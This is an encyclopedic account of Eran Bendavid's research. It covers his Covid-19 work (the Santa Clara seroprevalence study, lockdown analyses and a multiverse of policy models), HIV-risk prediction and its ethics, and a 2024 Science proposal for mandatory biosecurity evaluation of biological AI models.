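On 24 March 2020, as much of the United States was shutting down, Bendavid and Bhattacharya published an opinion article in *The Wall Street Journal*, "Is the Coronavirus as Deadly as They Say?" They argued that nobody knew how many people had caught the virus, because most infected people were never tested, and that if that number was very large, the share who died was very small. They suggested that the epidemic might kill 20,000 or 40,000 Americans rather than the 2 million in some projections, and that a universal quarantine might not be worth the harm it would cause.

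They were right that the number of infections was unknown and that the country needed to measure it, but the death toll they suggested was far too low. American deaths passed 100,000 by the end of May, despite the restrictions, and later passed a million.

### The Santa Clara antibody study

Ten days after the article appeared, Bendavid and 16 colleagues, including Bhattacharya, began to measure infections in Santa Clara County, where Stanford is, through seroprevalence, the share of the population whose blood carries antibodies to the virus. They posted the results on 17 April in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020), a preprint, meaning a paper released before peer review.

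The team recruited participants through Facebook advertisements aimed at county residents, and 3,285 adults registered within 24 hours. Each could bring one child. On 3 and 4 April, participants drove to one of three sites, where staff took a small blood sample for a rapid test. Of the 3,330 people with usable results, 50 (1.5%) tested positive.

The volunteers were not representative of the county. They were 63% female, and only 8% were Hispanic, compared with 26% of residents. The team therefore gave more weight to volunteers from underrepresented groups and ZIP codes, which nearly doubled the estimate to 2.81%. They then corrected for test errors under different assumptions about the test's accuracy and arrived at 2.49% to 4.16%, or 48,000 to 81,000 infections in a county with 956 confirmed cases.

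The team then calculated an infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. Fifty residents had died by 10 April, and the team projected about 100 deaths by 22 April to allow for the three weeks between infection and death. A hundred deaths among 48,000 to 81,000 infections gives a rate of 0.12% to 0.2%.

When few people have had an infection, many of the positive results from even a very good test are false. A test that wrongly flags 0.5% of uninfected people would give about 17 false positives among 3,330. At 1.5% it would give 50, the total number of positives the team found. The manufacturer had tried the test on 371 samples taken before the pandemic and reported 2 false positives, or about 0.5%. But with so few samples the true rate could have been as high as 1.9%, so the test data in the first version could not rule out that every positive was false.

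The team warned that if the test's false-positive rate was above 2.1%, their estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero. This threshold allows more false positives than one of 1.5% because it is based on the weighted figure of 2.81%. Weighting could raise the figure so much only because positives were more common in the groups with few volunteers, where a few false positives would each have counted several times.

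Tests were scarce in early April 2020, so people who had recently been ill had a good reason to volunteer when an advertisement offered one. Only 50 people tested positive, so a small number of such volunteers could distort the result. If 25 of the 50 came because they suspected they had had Covid-19, excluding them would roughly halve the raw rate. Weighting by sex, ethnicity and postal area does not correct for this. There was also bias in the other direction, because people who could not spare the time or had no car were less likely to come, and many of them were at higher risk.

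Hundreds of scientists sent or published comments, and on 30 April Bendavid and colleagues posted a revised version that named the choice of volunteers as its main limitation. They had also gathered much more evidence on the test, with 3,324 samples from people assumed not to have had the virus. The false-positive rate was still 0.5%, now with an interval of 0.3% to 0.8%. The test detected 82.8% of true infections. The correction for both errors is

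true share = (share positive − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

which for the unweighted sample is (1.5% − 0.5%) ÷ (82.8% − 0.5%), or 1.2%. The table shows how the estimates changed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | First version, April 2020 | Revised version, April 2020 | Published paper, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 3,330 | 3,330 | 3,328 |
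| Corrected for test errors only | not given | 1.2% (0.7–1.8) | 1.2% (0.7–1.8) |
| Corrected and weighted | 2.49% to 4.16%, depending on test accuracy | 2.8% (1.3–4.7) | 2.8% (1.3–4.2) |
| Infections, from the weighted figure | 48,000–81,000 | 54,000 | 53,000 |

The central estimate barely changed, but its uncertainty grew considerably. With 94 deaths by 22 April, the revised fatality rate was 0.17%. Dividing those deaths by the 23,000 infections implied by the unweighted figure would give 0.41%, so weighting affects the rate more than correcting for false positives does.

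The *International Journal of Epidemiology* published the final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, in 2021. The team added age to the weights, which the earlier version had clearly needed, because people over 65 made up 13% of the county but only 5% of the volunteers. They concluded that infection was likely more widespread than the case count indicated, and that places like Santa Clara were still far from herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic to shrink.

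Others were less sure about the numbers. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites two outside reanalyses, with ranges of 0% to 2.1% and 0.27% to 3.21%. Another group tested blood from the San Francisco Bay Area in early April and reported antibodies in 0.1% of 1,000 blood donors and 0.26% of 387 people in hospital for non-respiratory problems (*SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood*). Donors are healthier than average and may have been more careful, but these rates are so far below 2.8% that the weighted estimate looks too high.

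The study was right that infections far outnumbered confirmed cases, as surveys elsewhere soon showed. Its low estimate of the fatality rate, which mattered more for policy, has held up less well. Later in 2020, a meta-analysis of many studies by Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone estimated the rate at 0.68%, four times the revised Santa Clara figure. The rate varies greatly with age, so a fairly young and wealthy county could have had a lower one, but the sample was too small and too self-selected to show it.

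### Stay-at-home orders

In *Assessing mandatory stay-at-home and business closure effects* (*European Journal of Clinical Investigation*, 2021), Bendavid, Oh, Bhattacharya and Ioannidis studied the growth of cases in regions of ten countries in early 2020. Eight of the countries, including France, Italy and the United States, had ordered people to stay at home or businesses to close. Sweden and South Korea had relied on milder measures, such as distancing advice or testing and tracing. To estimate the effect of the stricter orders, the team used a difference-in-differences method to compare each of the eight countries with Sweden and with South Korea.

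Growth slowed significantly after governments acted in nine of the ten countries, including Sweden and South Korea. The team found no clear extra benefit from the stricter orders in any country. For France, the estimated effect was a 7% increase in growth compared with Sweden, with an interval from a 5% decrease to a 19% increase. The team concluded that it could not exclude small benefits.

Small benefits can matter a great deal in an epidemic. Cases that grow by 10% a day multiply about 17-fold in 30 days, while cases that grow by 8% a day multiply about 10-fold. Sweden and South Korea also differed from France in many ways besides policy, which makes them doubtful comparisons. Besançon and colleagues made related objections in a letter to the journal, *Sample size, timing, and other confounding factors*. Bendavid and his co-authors replied there, but a reply could not fix the problem of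 having only two comparison countries. The study gives reason to doubt that the orders had a very large effect on early case growth beyond that of milder measures, but it is weak evidence that they had no added effect.

### Nearly 100,000 models

Much of the argument over these papers was about choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as which countries to compare and how long to wait for a policy to work. In *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (*Science Advances*, 2024), Bendavid and Chirag Patel, a data scientist at Harvard, tried to cover all such choices at once with a multiverse analysis. They took daily data on 16 kinds of government response in 181 countries in 2020 and 2021, and four outcomes: cases, estimated infections, Covid-19 deaths and excess deaths from all causes. They built 99,736 models by combining these with different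 time lags, control variables and ways of measuring change.

In 42% of the models, outcomes improved after governments tightened their response. No outcome or type of policy had a clear majority of strongly favourable or unfavourable results. Bendavid and Patel concluded that strong claims about the effects of government responses may lack empirical support.

The method is good at exposing fragile results. If a researcher reports that closing schools cut deaths, but most equally sensible models of the same data don't show this, there is reason to suspect that the finding depends on how the researcher set up the analysis. The same applies to a claim that closures did harm.

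The analysis cannot show that the policies failed. Governments usually tightened restrictions when infections were rising, so deaths often rose in the following weeks even if the restrictions were saving lives. Nearly all the models share this problem, and running more of them does not reduce it. The 42% figure also cannot establish which conclusion is correct, because a few well-designed models could be right and thousands of poor ones wrong. Pandemic restrictions were also harder to study than the Mexico City Policy because their timing was not set by outside events such as American elections.

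Bendavid's writing on the pandemic is thus mostly about how little the evidence could support. His *Wall Street Journal* article with Bhattacharya comes closest to opposing lockdowns, but they made their case conditional on a low fatality rate. In the revised Santa Clara paper, he and his co-authors wrote that their estimates "do not advocate for or refute" any such measure. Bhattacharya and two other scientists, but not Bendavid, later wrote the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, which called for people at low risk to resume normal life while society protected the vulnerable.

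## AI and biosecurity: the 2024 article in Science and what followed

Before the *Science* article, the closest Bendavid had come to AI was trying to predict who had HIV. Health ministries cannot test everyone, so they need to know which groups are most likely to have undiagnosed HIV. Bendavid worked on this problem with Chirag Patel, the Harvard data scientist who later helped him run nearly 100,000 models of Covid-19 policy.

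### Predicting HIV from survey answers

Epidemiologists usually test a few suspected risk factors. In *Systematic identification of correlates of HIV infection*, Patel, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2018) instead tested almost everything the Demographic and Health Surveys had recorded about Zambian women. They used surveys of 5,715 women from 2007 and 15,433 from 2013–14, each with about 700 social, economic and behavioural indicators. HIV was associated with 102 indicators in the first survey and 182 in the second. Testing hundreds of indicators at once produces some links by chance, so the 79 found in both surveys are the most credible.

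The odds of infection were about four times as high for widows as for other women, and lower for women who owned a bicycle than for those who did not. These associations may not be causal. For example, many of the widows had probably lost husbands to AIDS. In the study's preprint, *Systematic Identification of Correlates of HIV-1 Infection*, the team reported that the indicators together gave an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.82. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen woman with HIV above a randomly chosen woman without it, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

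In *The demographic and socioeconomic correlates of behavior and HIV infection status* (2022), Patel, Claypool and colleagues extended the search to more than 600,000 people in 29 African countries, again with Bendavid as senior author. They tested 7,251 variables for women and 6,288 for men, and about 5% passed a strict statistical threshold. In 17 countries, women who headed their households had on average 2.5 times the odds of infection, but heading a household accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who had HIV. Results like these could help a ministry decide which groups to offer tests, but they would be a poor way to judge any one person.

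### The ethics of the predictions

Both searches ran logistic regression, an old statistical method, thousands of times. Bendavid and Patel also led a project, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that used machine learning to predict HIV risk from the same surveys. No regulation specifically prohibited the project, but the researchers doubted that existing ethical rules were adequate. Anyone who registers can download the survey data, which include people's wealth, marital status and the location of their village or neighbourhood.

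Nichol, Bendavid and colleagues put the problem to outside experts in a 2021 study, *Diverse experts' perspectives on ethical issues of using machine learning*. Bendavid helped conceive the study and, with the Stanford bioethicist Mildred Cho, wrote the scenario the experts read. The team adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions, each building on the last. Delphi studies usually seek consensus, but this one was also meant to record disagreement. The team invited 35 specialists in informatics, African public health and bioethics, and 22 agreed to take part. Sixteen answered the first round and ten answered each of the other two.

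All 16 first-round respondents rated the risk of stigmatising groups as "absolutely essential" to consider, and 14 gave individual privacy the same rating. Some feared that governments would misuse the results, or that the research could put gay people in legal danger where homosexuality is a crime. The panel also wanted African researchers involved at every stage. In the last round, respondents supported publishing how well a model predicts HIV rather than listing individual risk factors. They were less willing to hold back findings that health officials could use, and most thought the existing ethics review was sufficient.

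Only ten people took part in the later rounds, so the study is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how many share each worry. The informatics specialists all had their main posts in the United States, and the team was asking about its own project. Still, through this study Bendavid had already worked on when researchers should limit access to data and models that others could misuse, a question the *Science* article later raised about a much larger danger.

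### How Bendavid came to the Science article

*AI and biosecurity*, which *Science* published on 23 August 2024, lists Bendavid sixth among its ten authors. The lead authors, who contributed equally, were Doni Bloomfield, a legal scholar at Fordham University, and Jaspreet (Jassi) Pannu, a physician. They and three other authors, including Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, belonged to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological threats. The other five were at Stanford.

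The article does not state who wrote which part, and no public account explains who invited Bendavid. Pannu is his most likely link to the article. According to the Center for Health Security's profile *Jassi Pannu, MD*, she spent a decade at Stanford, where she trained in medicine and held a health policy fellowship. She was also an affiliate of Stanford's Center for Innovation in Global Health, where Bendavid was a faculty fellow. The *Science* article lists both in the departments of medicine and health policy.

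Another possible link is Steven Asch, a Stanford physician and the seventh author. Stanford Health Care's list of Bendavid's publications includes earlier papers with Asch on breast cancer screening laws, on health aid and opinion of the United States, and on overprescribed antibiotics. The other three Stanford authors, Madelena Ng, Ashley Lewis and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had helped to write the paper on Evo, an AI model that learns from genomes, and the Johns Hopkins authors brought experience of biosecurity policy. Bendavid may have contributed his knowledge of infectious disease or of how to evaluate policy, but this is a guess from his background.

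Several Johns Hopkins authors acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much of the research on AI and pandemic risks, and Pannu acknowledged the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bendavid named no funder, so the funding gives no indication that he had moved into the field of AI safety.

### What the article proposed

A biological AI model that can design a harmless virus to carry gene therapy might also help someone design a dangerous one. Aware of this risk, many developers had signed a statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, promising to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Pillay (2024), in *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*, counted 175 signatories. Cicero and Inglesby had signed as supporters. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promises but considered them insufficient, because academics are under pressure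 to publish quickly, few model developers know much about biosecurity, and no standard test existed. They pointed out that society does not rely on promises alone when laboratories handle live Ebola virus.

They therefore asked governments to make pre-release evaluation, meaning tests for dangerous capabilities before a model becomes available, a legal requirement for two classes of model:

- models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data
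- models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity to spread

All other biological models would be exempt from the requirement. The authors thought that trying to control most AI research in biology would do more harm than good, but they wanted regulators to be able to adjust the definitions as the technology changed.

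In the United States, Congress would give a federal agency the power to have these models evaluated independently. Working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body founded to design such tests, the agency would check whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity and treatment. Asking a model to produce something dangerous could itself be dangerous, so evaluators could use proxy tests, such as checking whether an AI system that controls laboratory robots can complete a comparable task with a harmless organism. Officials would decide in advance what result counted as a meaningful increase in capability.

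They would then decide, "with a presumption toward openness", whether to restrict the model. One option is to let people use it only through an interface that its developer controls, while withholding the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Before releasing its model, the Evo team tried to prevent misuse by excluding from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Within weeks of the release, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. These viruses came from a benign family, so no harm resulted, but an evaluation of the original Evo alone would not have shown what the altered model could do. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that regulators must allow for such changes, but did not explain in detail how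 an evaluator would anticipate everything that later users might add.

The rule would apply to private companies as well as to laboratories with government grants. Companies had already built some of the leading models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Much of American research oversight covers only federally funded work, but the Food and Drug Administration's ethical standards for trials that support drug approvals are a precedent for including private companies.

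Bendavid and his co-authors also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, and they counted where developers worked to see how much the United States could achieve alone. Of 59 publications on biological models, 58% had at least one American author, compared with 19% for the United Kingdom and 14% each for China and Germany. Among the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had an American author. An American law would therefore have covered most of the leading models of 2024, but developers could later move or release their work elsewhere.

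### Would the rule have covered Evo 2?

Evo 2, which Brixi and colleagues released in 2025, is a useful test of the first class because it is one of the largest biological models. Its biggest version has 40 billion parameters, or weights, and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

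That is about 1/45 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Evo 2 would probably fall outside the second class too, because its developers used public genomes and again excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes.

The 10²⁶ threshold came from a 2023 White House executive order, which applied it to AI models in general. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order required developers to report to the government above a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Training Evo 2 took about 22 times that many operations. Bendavid and his co-authors offered 10²⁶ only as an example in *Science*, and they did not believe that the models of 2024 posed a substantial risk, so they would not have minded much if a rule covered none of them. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss a future model that was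 dangerous at the size of Evo 2.

### The objections

The biochemist David Baker and the geneticist George Church had written in *Science* earlier in 2024 that protein design could be misused. They wanted safeguards at the point where a design becomes physical material. A genetic sequence on a computer harms nobody, and most people who want to turn one into DNA order it from a company. On this view, there is less reason to interfere with the AI models if those companies screen their orders.

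Bloomfield and colleagues also wanted mandatory screening but said it would not be enough. No country legally required it at the time, and a new American rule applied only to buyers with federal funding. Even a universal rule would leave gaps, because skilled people can make genetic material without ordering it ready-made. This is a good reason not to rely on screening alone. Evaluation has gaps too, since people can alter a model after release or use one from a country that doesn't require evaluation, whereas screening works whichever model produced the design. The two measures are best seen as partial barriers with different gaps, which is close to the article's position.

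Other critics questioned whether there was enough evidence to regulate at all. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that making biological weapons is "very complex" and that researchers should understand the models' capabilities before governments regulate them. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research on chatbots and on biological tools. They judged it immature and often speculative, and found no sign of an immediate risk from the models of the time.

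Bendavid and his co-authors conceded much of this in *Science*, writing that current models might be unable to contribute substantially to a pandemic pathogen, partly because good data on what makes pathogens dangerous were scarce. They based their case on future models, arguing that scientists could already produce such data, would soon produce more at lower cost, and could then train models on them. Cicero told Pillay that the risks could appear "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less".

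Thin evidence is a weaker objection to testing than to a ban, because testing would give officials better evidence. Few people would test the models unless required to. As late as May 2025, Pannu and colleagues wrote that no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. But a legal requirement needs tests that measure something relevant, and nobody had yet agreed on those, which is where Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is strongest. A government could first fund evaluations and then make them compulsory once they were reliable, though dangerous models might be released in the meantime.

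### What has happened to the proposals

At first, American policy moved toward the article's recommendations. In October 2024, a national security memorandum called for classified tests of whether advanced AI could create or worsen biological threats. In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order, ending the requirement to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal evaluation of leading AI systems for biological risks. It also called for federally funded institutions to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and check their customers. It did not propose mandatory evaluation of biological models before release.

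The central proposal does not appear to have become law. *AIxBio*, the Center for Health Security's list of its work on AI and biology up to June 2026, includes testimony from December 2025, comments to agencies and new proposals, but nothing about implementing such a law. The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap, because it exempts models used only for scientific research. In November 2025, the Center published an article titled "Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law — For Now".

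The evidence of risk has since become stronger. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues quoted the Evo team's description of its generated bacterial genomes as a "blurry image". In September 2025 King and colleagues reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The result shows that a model can design a complete, working virus, but it does not prove that a model could design a human pathogen, because these viruses do not infect people and their genomes are tiny compared with those of bacteria.

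When the article appeared, Axios reported that experts at OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, among others, saw no added risk of a biological weapon from the language models of the day. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The article's first class covers models trained on very large amounts of biological data and does not clearly include general-purpose chatbots, but Cicero told Pillay that pre-release reviews should also cover highly capable language models.

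Several of the *Science* authors have continued to develop the proposals. In a 2025 paper, Pannu and colleagues argued that evaluators should test what a model can do rather than whether it contains information about particular pathogens on a list, since a list cannot include organisms that do not yet exist. They wanted evaluators to begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics. They considered only one of their examples fully realised and scientifically validated.

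The *Science* article called for good practice in sharing sensitive data but dealt mostly with finished models. The next proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), set out five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how to make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms. Researchers could still use the most sensitive data inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they run their own code and only checked results can leave. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

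The authors had some evidence that data matter this much. Evo 2 performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans, which its developers had left out of its training data. When a group including some of the same authors trained it further on such viruses, it became better at predicting their genetic sequences and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Restricting the data could therefore make it safer to release a model's weights, because outsiders would lack the data needed to add the missing capability.

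However, the plan covers only newly created data, and much viral sequence data is already public. It also rests on the assumption that the most worrying capabilities require data from experiments on how viruses behave. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if large models could learn enough from such data. The paper calls full self-regulation by researchers "likely inappropriate". Its plan, like the proposals in the 2024 article, would bind private laboratories as well as those with government support.

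Five of the ten *Science* authors, Pannu, Bloomfield, Zhu, Cicero and Inglesby, wrote the 2025 paper with others. Bloomfield, Pannu and Hernandez-Boussard worked on the 2026 data proposal. Pannu, Cicero, Inglesby and two colleagues wrote another 2026 paper, on weighing the risks and benefits of such research before it begins. Bendavid is not an author of any of the three. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites both the *Science* article and the paper on weighing risks and benefits.

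He doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about AI on his own, either. Axios quoted Cicero and Inglesby on the *Science* article, and Pillay quoted only Cicero. Bendavid's description of his research for Stanford Health Care covers war, pollution, natural hazards and health aid, but not AI. His known views on AI are therefore those he shared with nine co-authors in 2024, and nothing public shows whether he would still choose the same threshold or put the same weight on evaluation.
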